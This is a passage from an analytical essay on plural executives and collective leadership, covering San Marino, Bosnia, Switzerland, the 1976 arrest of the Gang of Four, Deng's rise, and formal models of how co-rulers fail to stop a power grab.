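San Marino's parliament elects two Captains Regent every six months. They take office on 1 April and 1 October and cannot serve again for three years. When they leave, citizens can file complaints about what they did or failed to do in office, and a constitutional panel judges them. The practice of electing two people for six months goes back at least to 1243.

A Captain Regent has almost no time to build a following and knows that a review is coming. Regents could not carry out a long programme under this arrangement, but they do not need to, because a separate cabinet does most of the governing. An ambitious politician would therefore gain little by seizing the regency. From 1923 to 1943 the local Fascist party ran the country while new regents continued to take office twice a year. The tenure rules preserved the office but did not stop one party from controlling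 the regents.

### Bosnia's presidency

The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, gave Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs one seat each in Bosnia's presidency. Voters in the Federation, the half of the country where most Bosniaks and Croats live, elect the Bosniak and Croat members. Voters in the other half, Republika Srpska, elect the Serb member. Members serve four years, and the chair rotates every eight months, so each member chairs twice (RTV Slon, *Predsjedništvo BiH počelo mandat*). The presidency conducts foreign policy, appoints ambassadors and proposes the state budget.

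Two members can outvote the third if attempts to reach agreement have failed. The third can then declare that the decision damages a vital interest of the part of the country that elected him. If two-thirds of the relevant regional legislators agree within ten days, the decision is void. This protects each group from the other two, but it also rewards politicians for refusing to compromise, since none of them needs votes from the other groups.

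Bosnia's ninth presidency since the war took office on 16 November 2026. Its Croat member, Darijana Filipović, said it would not be honest to promise that the three members would speak with one voice. ABC Color's *Asume funciones la presidencia tripartita de Bosnia-Herzegovina elegida en octubre* (2026) describes some of the results of this disagreement. Bosnia has been a candidate for the European Union since 2022, but membership talks have not begun because its leaders cannot agree on judicial reforms or a chief negotiator. Bosnian Serb leaders block NATO membership. After the 2018 and 2022 elections, parties took months to form governments.

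The presidency is also subject to an outside enforcer, the internationally appointed High Representative, who can impose laws and dismiss officials. One High Representative dismissed the presidency's Croat member, Ante Jelavić, in 2001, and another dismissed Dragan Čović, also a member of the presidency, in 2005. A European military force, which took over from NATO in 2004, also remains in the country.

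Foreign supervision has probably helped the presidency survive, but it may also have made deadlock easier to tolerate, because local leaders can leave unpopular decisions to an outsider. In her first speech in November, Željka Cvijanović, the Serb member, criticised decisions imposed from abroad and called on local politicians to take more responsibility. Her complaint could be partly right, even though her party has an interest in weakening the High Representative because it wants to move powers from the state back to Republika Srpska.

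Bosnia's Croats have a different objection, which is that Bosniaks outnumber them in the Federation and can help decide who fills the Croat seat. Many Croats believe Željko Komšić won the seat four times this way. Filipović, who replaced him, wants to change the election law. A reserved seat does not protect a group's share of power if people outside the group can choose who fills it.

### Why some of them lasted

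Switzerland's council is more than a century older than the magic formula, which gets much of the credit for the country's stability. All seven members were Radicals until 1891, so sharing seats among parties cannot explain how the council survived its first four decades. The Radicals had won a short civil war in 1847, so the country was not especially peaceful when the council began. Sharing seats has probably helped since 1891, by giving every large party something to lose.

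Courts do not seem to explain much about why Switzerland's plural executive has lasted either, since Swiss judges cannot strike down a federal law. Federalism may matter more. Switzerland's 26 cantons have their own police and raise their own taxes, so someone who seized the federal government would still not control most of the country's policing. But Bosnia's two halves use their autonomy to block the central government, and Yugoslavia's republics used theirs to leave, even though Yugoslavia's chair rotated yearly, much like Switzerland's.

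The explanation that little was at stake fits San Marino best, and perhaps Bosnia, where the presidency controls much less than a normal government does. It doesn't fit Switzerland, whose council runs the national government, or Uruguay, where both councils had a say in appointments throughout a growing public sector.

Neutrality has probably helped Switzerland keep its plural executive. The country has not fought a foreign war since 1815, so no Swiss general has won soldiers' loyalty abroad and then used it to seize power at home, as Caesar and Bonaparte did. But Uruguay was also at peace in 1933, when its president dissolved the council that shared executive power with him.

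In all four countries, parliament or voters choose the members, so nobody can pack the executive by dismissing colleagues. Uruguay's earlier council was chosen this way too, but that didn't stop Terra from abolishing the whole body in 1933. Election by parliament or voters seems to protect shared rule only if no single person commands the army and police. The Swiss council and Uruguay's council of 1952 met both conditions.

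We cannot tell from four countries which of these explanations is right, because Switzerland has nearly all the supposed advantages at once. The four cases show that a plural executive can govern for generations, and that one can end without a dictator taking over. But copying the Swiss council's rules does not reproduce its results. *Collegiate Executives and Direct Democracy in Switzerland and Uruguay* (2008) attributes the two countries' different results to their different contexts.

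Uruguay's two councils are a closer comparison because they had the same country, the same parties and, in Herrera, one of the same party leaders. Uruguayan presidents carried out self-coups in 1933, 1942 and 1973, and none took place in the fifteen years when the council governed without a president. But that could easily be chance, since the other 39 years between 1919 and 1973 averaged only one coup every thirteen years.

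## Whether control of the army and police decides who wins

Control of the army and police can decide who wins, but the office that commands the troops is evidently less useful if the officers would rather listen to someone else. In 1933 Uruguay's elected council could do nothing against a president who controlled the army and police. But Leon Trotsky headed the Red Army when he began losing to Stalin, and Hua Guofeng was chairman of China's Central Military Commission when Deng Xiaoping pushed him aside.

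### Four explanations of who wins

Scholars usually explain leadership contests in one of four ways, and each implies something different about how the rivals should behave:

- If votes decide, the winner has a majority in the body that formally chooses the leader, and rivals spend their time canvassing its members.
- If patronage decides, the winner is whoever gave the most voters their jobs.
- If policy decides, the winner has the programme that the middle of the group prefers, and rivals disagree in ways their colleagues can see.
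- If force decides, rivals try to win over commanders before they do anything else, and any vote comes afterwards.

In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), Torigian groups explanations based on votes, patronage and policy as an "economic model" of politics, in which leaders exchange benefits for support and soldiers automatically enforce the result. He argues that this model works only where the rules are clear and a third party upholds them, and that neither condition held in the Soviet or Chinese leadership.

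His alternative, the "authority model", consists of three claims. Personal prestige counts for more than policy or patronage, so damaging information about a rival's past is a powerful weapon. Rivals fight over which body decides, because different bodies would reach different decisions. And the army and police have some choice about whose orders to obey.

Torigian tests the two models on four contests: Beria's arrest in 1953, Khrushchev's victory in June 1957, the arrest of the Gang of Four in 1976, and Hua's fall between 1977 and 1981. He considers these hard cases for his own view because communist parties ran unusually well organised dictatorships, and after Stalin and Mao everyone knew how much harm one-man rule had done. Those are good reasons to expect formal rules to matter. But both dictators left behind many grudges and incriminating files, so these contests were probably an easy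 test for the claim about damaging information.

### The arrest of the Gang of Four

Mao died on 9 September 1976. Hua, his chosen successor, was premier and first vice-chairman of the party. The Gang of Four were Mao's widow Jiang Qing, Zhang Chunqiao, Yao Wenyuan and Wang Hongwen. They had risen through the Cultural Revolution, the campaign Mao began in 1966 against supposed enemies inside the party. That campaign had wrecked the careers of many veteran officials.

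Zhang and Wang Hongwen held two of the four seats on the Politburo's Standing Committee. Hua and Marshal Ye Jianying, the informal leader of the old generals, held the other two. Hua had the advantage in the full Politburo, since the Gang had four votes and at least six members supported acting against them. Ye at first planned to have the Politburo criticise the Gang at a meeting some time after Mao's funeral and move Zhang and others to lower posts, while Jiang stayed on as a figurehead.

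Hua thought this was too dangerous, because the Gang could appeal to the Central Committee, where they had many supporters. Ye and another party elder, Chen Yun, went through its membership several times but could not be sure of winning. When the Politburo member Wu De spoke in favour of a meeting, his colleague Li Xiannian asked whether he knew how Khrushchev had come to power. Wu knew that the Central Committee had overruled the Presidium in 1957.

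Hua therefore decided to have all four arrested without warning. Wang Dongxing, who commanded the unit that guarded the top leaders, planned the operation. Ye got the regular forces ready in case it went wrong. He had already spoken separately to the heads of the army, navy and air force, and on 5 October he told General Yang Chengwu to stay by the telephone. Wang's unit made the arrests on 6 October, and soldiers from the Beijing garrison helped occupy the central radio and television stations.

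That night Wang Dongxing told the Politburo that the Gang had been preparing a coup. Hua may have believed this, but historians who have examined the evidence think there was no such plan.

The Gang's allies still controlled Shanghai and its militia. Some wanted to fight, and one suggested closing the ports and holding out for years. Ma Tianshui, a senior Shanghai official, had complained that the evidence against the Gang was thin. But on 13 October he told his colleagues, "The militia simply cannot resist the military." They gave in, and the Central Committee approved the purge the following July.

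### What explains the result in 1976

A count of Politburo votes would have predicted the right winner, but it doesn't explain why Hua avoided a vote. He avoided one because the Central Committee, the next body up, might have reversed the decision. By the time the Committee met, the Gang had been in custody for nine months, and Committee members had little to gain by objecting. The Gang's supporters there, whom patronage theories would count as an asset, were therefore useless to them.

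Policy differences explain less of the Gang's defeat than they do in the official story of radicals against moderates. Torigian finds that the Gang accepted much of the work of repairing the economy, and that the new leaders at first presented the arrests as a triumph of the Cultural Revolution. But he also reports that Hua wanted to raise economic growth quickly and expected Jiang to disrupt Politburo meetings. Hua therefore acted partly because of policy, even if policy did not determine who won.

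Prestige is a better explanation. A member's standing in this party depended heavily on what they had done before the communist victory of 1949, and the Gang had done little. Zhang claimed an earlier joining date than he was entitled to. Jiang, an actress in Shanghai in the 1930s, spent years suppressing gossip from that time and had records about herself destroyed.

The Gang's military posts gave them little power for the same reason. Zhang headed the army's political department but reportedly called the job a rubber stamp. Yao wrote in his diary, "I have no iron in my hand, just a pen." Ye had no unit as close to the Gang as Wang Dongxing's guards, but the generals respected him, so it was unlikely that anyone would come to the Gang's rescue.

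Hua's formal rank also helped. Ye told him that it would have been difficult to proceed without his go-ahead as the party's first vice-chairman. Hua's position made the guards' action look as if the leadership had ordered it, but the order still depended on the guards to carry it out.

### How Deng displaced Hua without an arrest

Deng was under house arrest when Mao died, and he returned to work in July 1977. By then Hua was party chairman, military chairman and premier. At the army's anniversary celebration that August, a giant portrait of Deng appeared on the stage, and the crowd stood and applauded. The party leadership issued a notice calling this a serious political incident, and staff officers made fun of the notice. Deng had been a senior commissar in some of the largest campaigns of the civil war, and many generals regarded him as their natural commander.

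Hua Guofeng and Deng Xiaoping agreed on most policies. Torigian gives Hua much of the credit for starting the reforms, and says Hua listened to colleagues while Deng was the autocrat. If the leadership had simply wanted moderate policies and shared power, Hua should have won.

Deng seems to have turned against Hua in the spring of 1978, partly over the navy. A destroyer had blown up in March, killing 134 people, and Deng criticised the navy's political commissar, Su Zhenhua. In the official version, Su complained to Hua, who promised to inspect the fleet, and Su began preparing 120 ships and 80 aircraft without telling the general staff, which Deng headed. The inspection never took place, and Hua later denied that Su had come to complain. As military chairman, Hua had every right to inspect ships, but Deng apparently saw the plan as an intrusion.

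In June Deng told an army conference that it was wrong merely to repeat Mao's words. Party propaganda officials were trying to shut down debate on this, so Deng's allies published an article about it in the army's newspaper. One party intellectual recalled that people "believed that the gun had spoken", and provincial leaders began declaring their support. At a party conference that winter, delegates went beyond Hua's agenda to demand justice for victims of the Cultural Revolution and criticise Wang Dongxing, by then a party vice-chairman.

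Deng pushed for China's invasion of Vietnam in early 1979, and it went ahead although several senior commanders had doubts. The invasion showed that the army obeyed him, but historians disagree about whether this was one of his reasons for wanting it.

Two people told Torigian that in June 1980 Ye asked Hua whether they should "do another smashing of the Gang of Four", this time against Deng. Hua refused. He offered to resign that August and lost the party and military chairmanships in June 1981, but kept a seat on the Standing Committee. Having commanded the guards in 1976 did not protect Wang Dongxing, who had already lost his place in the leadership in February 1980.

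If Ye did make this offer, Hua turned down at least some chance of using force. He said later that he had wanted to spare the country another struggle inside the party. He may also have doubted that the troops would obey. Hua never canvassed for votes either, though he might have done well. Hu Yaobang, who replaced him as party chairman, privately opposed removing him, and more than half of the party's 38 million members had joined during the Cultural Revolution. Deng's standing in the army was a great advantage, but Hua's unwillingness to fight makes it impossible to tell whether it would have been enough.

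### Do formal rules and policy matter more than this?

Shih, reviewing *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* in the *China Quarterly*, accepts that leaders backed by armed men had an advantage over ordinary committee members. But he thinks the book goes too far in dismissing institutions. Only a handful of people at the top could compete, and no county official tried to take over. Generals such as Zhukov commanded huge forces without seeking the top job, because they had absorbed the principle that the party controls the army. Shih adds that people can strengthen a rule by following it, even when no outsider enforces it.

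This seems right, and Torigian partly agrees. He describes these contests as a "knife fight with weird rules", in which plotters avoid breaking rules when they don't need to and losers rarely leave the party to fight from outside. Both accounts imply that the rules limited who could compete and how, but gave the losers little protection.

Shih also points out some gaps. It is puzzling that Zhang and Jiang could not defend themselves better, since they got on well with General Ding Sheng, who commanded the Nanjing military region in the mid-1970s. Nor is it clear why Hua, who had been China's minister of public security, did not use his ministry in the same way as Beria, whose ministry was central to the Soviet struggle of 1953.

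Wemheuer (2024), in another review of the book, objects that the policy differences were real. The radicals governed Shanghai and built a militia outside the army's control. Under Mao, both camps had to profess unity, so their silence about policy is weak evidence that they agreed. After their arrest, the Gang had good reason to play down their ambitions. Deng's reforms in the 1980s also went far beyond Hua's plans of 1977. Wemheuer thinks the book sometimes takes memoirs too literally, and he wonders whether Chinese historians' kinder view of Hua is partly due to Xi Jinping's rewriting of the reform era.

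Deng's later reforms don't prove that he already had them in mind in 1978. But rivals who kept silent about policy may still have disagreed. Torigian has strong evidence that they seldom argued openly about it, and weaker evidence that they would have governed alike. Their colleagues may have guessed at differences that nobody dared to write down.

### Why officers try to pick the winner

Hardly anyone fired a shot in 1976, because nobody needed to. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation, based partly on interviews with people who took part in coups in Ghana. He treats a coup as a coordination problem in which most officers have some preference about who governs, but care more about avoiding a battle with other units and not ending up on the losing side.

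If a colonel who mildly prefers the government expects the other units to support the plotters, he will join them or stay in his barracks, because resisting could get him shot and would achieve nothing. The other officers reason the same way about him. A small group can therefore win by convincing everyone that it has already won, and it can lose within hours if that belief fades. Plotters try to seize radio stations early because an officer who hears a broadcast learns what is happening and knows that all the others have heard the same thing.

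On this account, officers have practical reasons to care about votes and titles, because these help them guess which orders others will obey. General Kadijević wanted the Yugoslav presidency's approval in March 1991, and Bonaparte's allies obtained a decree before they moved troops in Brumaire. Prestige also helps officers guess, since one who knows that his colleagues admire Deng can expect them to follow Deng, whatever title Hua holds.

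Singh wrote about soldiers who overthrow governments. In contests between co-rulers, by contrast, the commanders may have a say in the decision themselves, as Ye and Zhukov did, but they still have to worry about what their subordinates will do.

### Dividing the armed forces

Rulers can make it harder for officers to coordinate a coup by splitting the armed forces among rival commanders, which political scientists call counterbalancing. Typically the ruler sets up a presidential guard, militia or police force outside the army's chain of command and keeps it near the capital. Anyone planning a coup must then win over both forces or expect them to fight each other.

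Erica De Bruin's study of more than a hundred countries, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), found that coups were more likely to fail where rulers had built security forces to counterbalance the army. But officers did not clearly attempt fewer coups there, and the risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force, probably because the army resented losing its position. Coups in these countries were also more likely to turn into civil wars. Sheena Chestnut Greitens's comparison of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines, *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), found that rival security agencies shared less information, and governments that knew less about their opponents tended to use more indiscriminate violence.

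These studies mostly concern one ruler protecting himself from his soldiers. Splitting the forces protects co-rulers from one another only if different members control different forces and none of them can replace all the commanders. Xi Jinping broke up the Chinese army's general departments in 2015–16, but the new offices all answered to him, so the change strengthened his position. The Roman triumvirs, by contrast, each had a complete army, and their quarrels became wars. China's forces were also divided in 1976, but Hua's side had the guards, the Beijing garrison and the main commanders, while the Gang had only a city militia.

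### The five collapses compared

In most of these contests the winner ended up with the main armed forces on his side. Stalin's defeat of Trotsky is the clearest exception. Force caused fewer of these victories than the pattern suggests, because officers also move towards whoever already seems to be winning. The last column of the table is a judgement about what might have happened, so it is less certain than the others.

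| Contest | Who commanded force | Was it used? | Could a vote have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 50–49 BC | Caesar and Pompey each had legions | Yes, in a civil war | Probably not. The senate voted for both to disarm and could not make them. |
| Rome, 36–30 BC | Each triumvir had an army, but Lepidus's men deserted him | Yes | No |
| France, 1799 | Bonaparte, after the Ancients gave him the Paris troops | Yes, to clear the Five Hundred | Possibly. The legislature's guard hesitated, and a vote to outlaw him might have swayed it. |
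| Soviet Union, 1923–29 | Trotsky headed the army until early 1925 | Not between the rivals | Yes. Party votes settled it, but officials who preferred Stalin influenced who could vote. |
| Soviet Union, 1953 | Beria had the secret police; Bulganin and Zhukov had the army | Yes, to arrest Beria | Unclear. He never got to address the Central Committee. |
| Soviet Union, 1957 | Zhukov had the army and Serov the KGB | Only to fly in voters and let them into the Kremlin | Yes, and the Central Committee's vote did. |
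| Yugoslavia, 1991 | General Kadijević, formally under the presidency | Yes, in Belgrade, Slovenia and Croatia, but not to remove the presidency | A fifth vote in March would have authorised the army to mobilise. It would probably not have saved the federation. |
| China, 1976 | Wang Dongxing had the guards, and Ye had the generals' respect | Yes, to arrest the Gang | Possibly, in the Central Committee |
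| China, 1977–81 | Hua formally, but many officers looked to Deng | Not against Hua | Possibly, if Hua had campaigned |
| China since 2012 | Xi, as military chairman | No troops against fellow Standing Committee members | Perhaps early on, but probably not by 2018, when the presidential term limit ended |

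## Why co-rulers often fail to stop a power grab

In 1924 Stalin's colleagues had Lenin's written advice to remove him as general secretary and the votes to do it, but they kept him. In most of the other collapses, too, co-rulers could probably still have stopped the eventual winner at an early stage. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026), an article in *Rationality and Society*, examines this puzzle. Some ruling coalitions are too weak to resist a leader who takes power from his own supporters, but others put up little resistance even though they could.

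Co-rulers often fail to stop a power grab partly because waiting can look sensible at every step until it is too late. They may also find it hard to act together, even when all of them would gain from doing so.

### How small grabs add up

Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models a dictator who can use his position to take power from the ruling coalition. The coalition can try to deter him by threatening a coup. In outline, the contest runs like this:

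1. The leader takes a little extra power, perhaps by giving a post to a loyalist or settling a question without the committee. His colleagues see hints of this, but the hints could have an innocent explanation.
2. The colleagues decide whether to rebel. They have no mild punishment available, and a rebellion may fail.
3. If they let the grab pass, the leader is stronger, so a later rebellion is less likely to succeed.
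4. The leader tries again. If he gets away with it often enough, his colleagues can no longer credibly threaten him.

*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) attributes the leader's success to two problems combined: his supporters can't fully see what he is doing, and nobody can make binding promises. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik, 2012) opens with Stalin, who began as an obscure associate of more famous revolutionaries and gradually defeated his rivals. One of the chapter's epigraphs, from Montesquieu, describes a prince who "insensibly" takes away the privileges of cities, meaning too gradually for people to notice.

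A simplified version of the colleagues' decision needs only a few symbols. Let q be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, which falls as the leader gains power. A successful rebellion is worth W to each colleague, and a failed one costs him L. If he stays quiet, his position is worth B if the leader has been honest and a smaller amount, A, if the leader has cheated. Let g be how likely he thinks it is that the leader has cheated. Rebelling is worthwhile only if

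qW − (1 − q)L > gA + (1 − g)B

or, rearranged,

q > [L + gA + (1 − g)B] / (W + L).

The leader also takes a risk. Suppose his present position is worth V to him, a grab would add G, his colleagues would rebel with probability s, and a rebellion would succeed with probability q. If he would lose everything in a successful rebellion, he can expect to gain from the grab only if (1 − sq)(V + G) > V. A bigger grab would increase G, but it would also be easier to see, which raises s. The leader therefore has a good reason to take power in small pieces.

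In this example with invented numbers, W, L and B are all 10 and A is 4. Just after the first grab, a rebellion would succeed 80 percent of the time, and each further grab lowers this by 6 percentage points. The colleagues become certain only after the third grab.

| After grab | How sure they are that he cheated (g) | Chance a rebellion would succeed (q) | Chance they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
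| 1 | 50% | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 60% | 74% | 82% |
| 3 | 100% | 68% | 70% |

The co-rulers never rebel, and each time they are right not to, given what they know. If they had been certain after the first grab that the leader was seizing power, a 70 percent chance of success would have been enough to justify rebelling, and they would have had an 80 percent chance. By the time they have good enough evidence, rebelling is no longer worth the risk.

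The result depends heavily on what the colleagues expect to happen to them. If they would lose only 2 in a failed rebellion, they would need a 50 percent chance of success after the third grab, and they would rebel. Khrushchev reduced the penalty for failure in this way when he gave his defeated rivals jobs in 1957, and his colleagues removed him seven years later. If the colleagues expected to be shot even if they stayed quiet, so that A was −10, they would rebel at any chance of success. Beria's colleagues seem to have been closer to that position in 1953. A cautious leader therefore leaves his colleagues something to lose, as Brezhnev did.

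The example treats the colleagues as one person and leaves out what both sides expect from later rounds. The leader in the example is also lucky, because in Svolik's model a leader may fall before he is secure enough to ignore his allies.

### What regular meetings can and cannot do

If uncertainty delays the colleagues' response, making the leader's conduct easier to see can help, but in Boix and Svolik's model it helps only while a rebellion could succeed.

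They begin with how many allies must turn against the leader. Suppose that governing requires the support of people who hold a share κ of all the power in the country. The leader holds λ himself and recruits just enough allies to make up the difference. The fraction of those allies who must defect to bring him down is

ρ* = (2κ − 1) / (κ − λ).

Suppose, for illustration, that κ is 60 percent. People outside the coalition then hold 40 percent, so a challenger with their support needs another 20 from the leader's allies. If the leader holds 10 percent, his allies hold 50, and two-fifths of them must defect. If he holds 30 percent, two-thirds must defect. As his share approaches 40 percent, nearly all of them must defect, and a few loyal allies are enough to save him.

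Each ally also gets a private, slightly different impression of what a challenger would offer, so he can't be sure how attractive the offer looks to the others. In equilibrium he joins the challenger only if the offer looks better to him than ρ*(r + b), where r is the punishment for a failed rebellion and b is what the leader pays him now. Raising his pay deters him as much as raising the punishment by the same amount, so a leader can keep his allies through generosity, fear or both.

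Meetings and accounts matter because the allies can't otherwise see how much there is to share. In a bad year an honest leader has nothing to give them, and a dishonest one can claim the same. The allies can then keep him honest only by being ready to rebel whenever he gives them nothing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one year in five is bad and such a rebellion succeeds half the time. An honest leader then has a 10 percent chance of losing power every year. Regular reviews of spending, or a council that discusses major policies, let the allies tell a bad year from a theft. The leader also benefits, because his allies no longer overthrow him by mistake.

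Boix and Svolik then ask how much a leader must care about the future to keep the bargain. Let δ, which is always below 1, measure this. With good information, he keeps the bargain if

δ ≥ μβ / [μβ + πφ(1 − μβ)]

where μβ is the allies' total share in a good year, π is the chance of a good year, and φ is the chance that a rebellion succeeds. Without good information, π − μβ replaces π(1 − μβ). That is a smaller number, so δ must be higher, and some leaders who would have kept the bargain will break it. But φ multiplies the last term in both cases. If it falls to zero, δ would have to equal 1, which is impossible. The allies then know exactly what the leader is doing and can't do anything about it.

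The Soviet Politburo provides some support for this. Its formal rules hardly changed under Stalin, even after he was strong enough to ignore them. Between 1950 and 1952, when he was ill and often away from Moscow, his lieutenants began to meet without him and returned to orderly procedure. They met about forty times a year, with fixed members, agendas and committees.

This fits the argument that rules depend on the balance of power, but it doesn't show that the rules restrained anybody. Mexico is better evidence of restraint. It had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades of independence, about one every nine months. After 1929 a single ruling party managed the succession, and a new president took office peacefully every six years. Boix and Svolik also find statistically that dictators with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. Some of the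 causation could run the other way, since a leader who already feels secure may be more willing to tolerate a legislature.

### Sharing the proceeds without sharing power

A leader can treat his colleagues well and still leave them unable to resist him. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) therefore call an arrangement power sharing only if it meets two conditions. The leader must share spoils, such as money, jobs or influence over policy, and he must give up enough power that he would lose something by breaking the deal. They call sharing only the spoils a "pure spoils transfer". Their examples include Saudi Arabia, where citizens get well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics. The jobs give them no way to enforce the deal.

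By this test, Bonaparte did not share power with his fellow consuls, Cambacérès and Lebrun. They had titles and good salaries, but he could decide without them. In the simplified model above, a good salary makes colleagues less likely to resist, because it raises the value of staying quiet without raising the chance that a rebellion succeeds.

One way for a leader to give up real power is through institutions, for example by letting colleagues control what comes up for decision or by strengthening someone outside the group who can enforce a power-sharing deal. Where institutions are weak, a leader's promise to respect them is no more believable than the promise to share power that they are supposed to secure. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22. Where institutions are strong, a small concession may lead to larger ones, and a leader who foresees this may refuse to make it.

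The other way to protect colleagues' share of power is to let them control armed force. This works without courts, but a colleague who has troops to defend his own share can also use them to take the leader's share. Khrushchev had this problem with Zhukov. He needed Zhukov's support in June 1957 and dismissed him that October.

A calculating dictator will share power only if his rivals could punish him for refusing, would leave him alone if he agreed, and would not demand more than he is willing to give up. These conditions are hard to meet, which helps explain why so many co-rulers turn out to have held paid positions without any bargaining power.

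### Factions and the fear of being next

Even colleagues who together have enough power to stop a leader may not trust one another enough to use it. Geddes and colleagues connect such factionalism to personalization. A united group can bargain with the leader collectively, but if it is split, he can offer one faction posts in return for help against another. Stalin, for example, allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, and then with Bukharin against all three.

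In *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, Kaire (2024) argues that elites who look powerful may still fail to challenge a dictator, because their interests differ and they can't settle on a time or a method. He disputes the common assumption that elites coordinate more easily as the dictator shares more power with them. Indexes of personal rule mostly record what the leader controls, while Kaire's measure also accounts for the obstacles that keep elites from acting together.

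This distrust can be rational. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin in which any subgroup with more power than the rest can expel them, and the survivors can't make a binding promise not to expel one another afterwards. Suppose four members have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker ones have a total of 12, so they can expel the strongest. Once he has gone, they are safe from each other, because no one is stronger than the other two combined. Two of them could expel the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse because his partner would expel him next.

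If three members of a ruling group have 12 units of power between them and a fourth has 10, the three can remove him. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin suggest that this resembles Beria's fall in 1953, with Beria as the member who has 10. If Stalin is added with 20, the other four have 22 between them and could remove him together. But the member with 10 has good reason to refuse, because he knows the other three would then be able to remove him. Without his help they are too weak to overthrow Stalin, so Stalin stays.

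The numbers are stylised, and the model fits later events less well. Under the model, the leaders who remained after Beria's fall in 1953 should have been a stable group, but Malenkov lost the premiership within twenty months. The model holds each member's power fixed, whereas Khrushchev was increasing his through appointments throughout this period.

In *Frenemies*, a dissertation on conflict inside dictators' inner circles, Cuttner (2021) writes that most dictators consolidating power move against only one or two people at a time. Saddam Hussein's mass arrests of senior Baath Party members in July 1979 were an exception. Attacking everyone at once could provoke a widely supported coup and leave nobody competent to run the government. It would also remove the other members' hope of being spared. But the leader often needs help to purge one colleague, and the power he gives a helper makes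 that person harder to purge later.

Banding together does not always protect co-rulers either. In Cuttner's model, a coalition of elites can attract more purge attempts, because defeating several rivals at once brings the dictator more power than defeating one. She also finds that both strong and weak dictators will start purges, depending on how uncertain the fight would be. A purge is therefore poor evidence of a leader's strength, which matters for the debate over what Xi's purges show.

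### Waiting for someone else to act

Colleagues who trust each other completely may still fail to act because of free riding. Removing a leader who has been taking everyone's power benefits all the others, including those who took no part. Each would therefore rather someone else took the risk, and if they all wait for that, nobody acts.

Free riding is hard to tell apart from factional distrust. Suppose two elite groups could each overthrow the leader. If free riding is the problem, each group should be less likely to attempt a coup when the other is strong, because it can leave the dangerous work to the other. Distrust should have the same effect, because a strong rival might take over after the coup.

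A third possible explanation for a lack of coup attempts is that a leader who faces two strong groups behaves better, so neither has much reason to attempt a coup. Counting coup attempts would also miss milder resistance, such as voting against the leader or refusing to confirm his candidate for a post.

Bystanders' behaviour after someone else has moved against the leader would be more informative. Free riders should be pleased and accept the result, while people who fear the challenger more than the leader should help the leader. On this test, the Soviet 1920s look like factionalism, since Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin each helped Stalin defeat his opponents at some point. October 1964 looks a little more like free riding, since most of the leadership went along once Brezhnev and Podgorny had done the dangerous organising. But the two had sounded out many of the others beforehand, so those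 people were not purely bystanders. Free riding is also harder to find in the historical record, because people who quietly wait leave little evidence of why.

### Why a larger group is not simply safer

A larger group is harder for a leader to take over because he has more people to replace, bribe or frighten. Milošević spent years gaining influence over four of the eight seats on Yugoslavia's collective presidency, and in March 1991 he still lacked the fifth vote he needed for a majority. Octavian, one of three co-rulers of Rome, removed Lepidus by winning over the soldiers in a single camp.

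But a larger group may also be slower to resist. Game theorists study a simple version of this problem called the volunteer's dilemma, in which one person can save everybody by acting, but whoever acts suffers a loss and nobody knows what the others will do. If that loss is a fraction c of what each member gains from being saved, and all n members are equally likely to act, the chance that nobody acts is c raised to the power n/(n − 1). With c at one quarter, it is 12.5 percent for a group of three and about 21 percent for a group of nine, because each member of the larger group relies more on the others to act.

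Real co-rulers can talk to each other to coordinate against a leader, but in a dictatorship this is dangerous because every additional person who hears of a plot can report it. The plotters who removed Khrushchev in 1964 needed months to canvass the Central Committee, and a warning reached his son before they were ready. Removing a leader also usually takes more than one person, and a larger group has more people who might join.

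It is therefore hard to name a best size, whether for a politburo or for a body that controls AGI. How members can resist may matter more than how many there are. When the Swiss parliament voted Blocher out in 2007, the election was already scheduled and the ballot was secret. His opponents still had to agree on a candidate, but no member of parliament had to be the first to challenge him openly, and those who voted against him risked very little if they lost.

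## How personal rule is measured and whether it reverses

The best-known measure for comparing personal rule across dictatorships is a yearly index by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz. It covers 1946 to 2010 and runs from 0 (no personal rule) to 1 (the most). Scores tend to jump after failed coups. They can fall, especially when a new leader takes over, but a lower score does not mean that shared rule has returned.

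### Eight signs of personal power

Geddes, Wright and Frantz look for eight signs of personal power in each dictatorship in each year:

| Security forces | Party and high office |
|---|---|
| The leader personally controls the security apparatus. | People get high office through personal loyalty to the leader. |
| He has created a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself. | He created a new support party after taking power. |
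| He promotes officers who are loyal to him or belong to his own group, or forces others to retire. | He chooses the party's executive committee. |
| He imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial. | The party has no executive committee, or the committee simply approves his decisions. |

They could just count the signs, but some reveal more about a leader's power than others. They therefore use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It assumes that each leader has a hidden level of personal power, θ, which makes each sign more likely. In the standard version with two parameters, the chance that a sign is present is

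P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the level of power at which the sign has a 50 percent chance of appearing, and a is how sharply the chance rises around that level. If a is 2 and b is 0.5, a leader whose θ is 0.5 has a 50 percent chance of showing the sign, and one whose θ is 1.5 has an 88 percent chance. The researchers estimate a and b for all eight signs together, find the θ that best fits each leader in each year, and put the results on the scale from 0 to 1.

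Sierra Leone's score is an example. Siaka Stevens became prime minister in 1968, and by late 1970 he was purging officers from the Temne ethnic group. In March 1971 some of the army's leaders tried to overthrow him and failed. Within weeks he had brought in troops from Guinea, proposed a new paramilitary force, and pushed through a constitution that gave him more control over appointments. He also put Joseph Momoh, an officer from his own ethnic group, in charge of the army.

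Stevens's score rose from 0.251 to 0.585, but the rise appears only in 1972 because, as *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) explains, the index describes each country as of 1 January. The increase was 133 percent, which looks very large partly because his starting score was low. The scale has no natural unit, so comparing changes in points is safer than comparing percentages.

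### How V-Dem's measures differ

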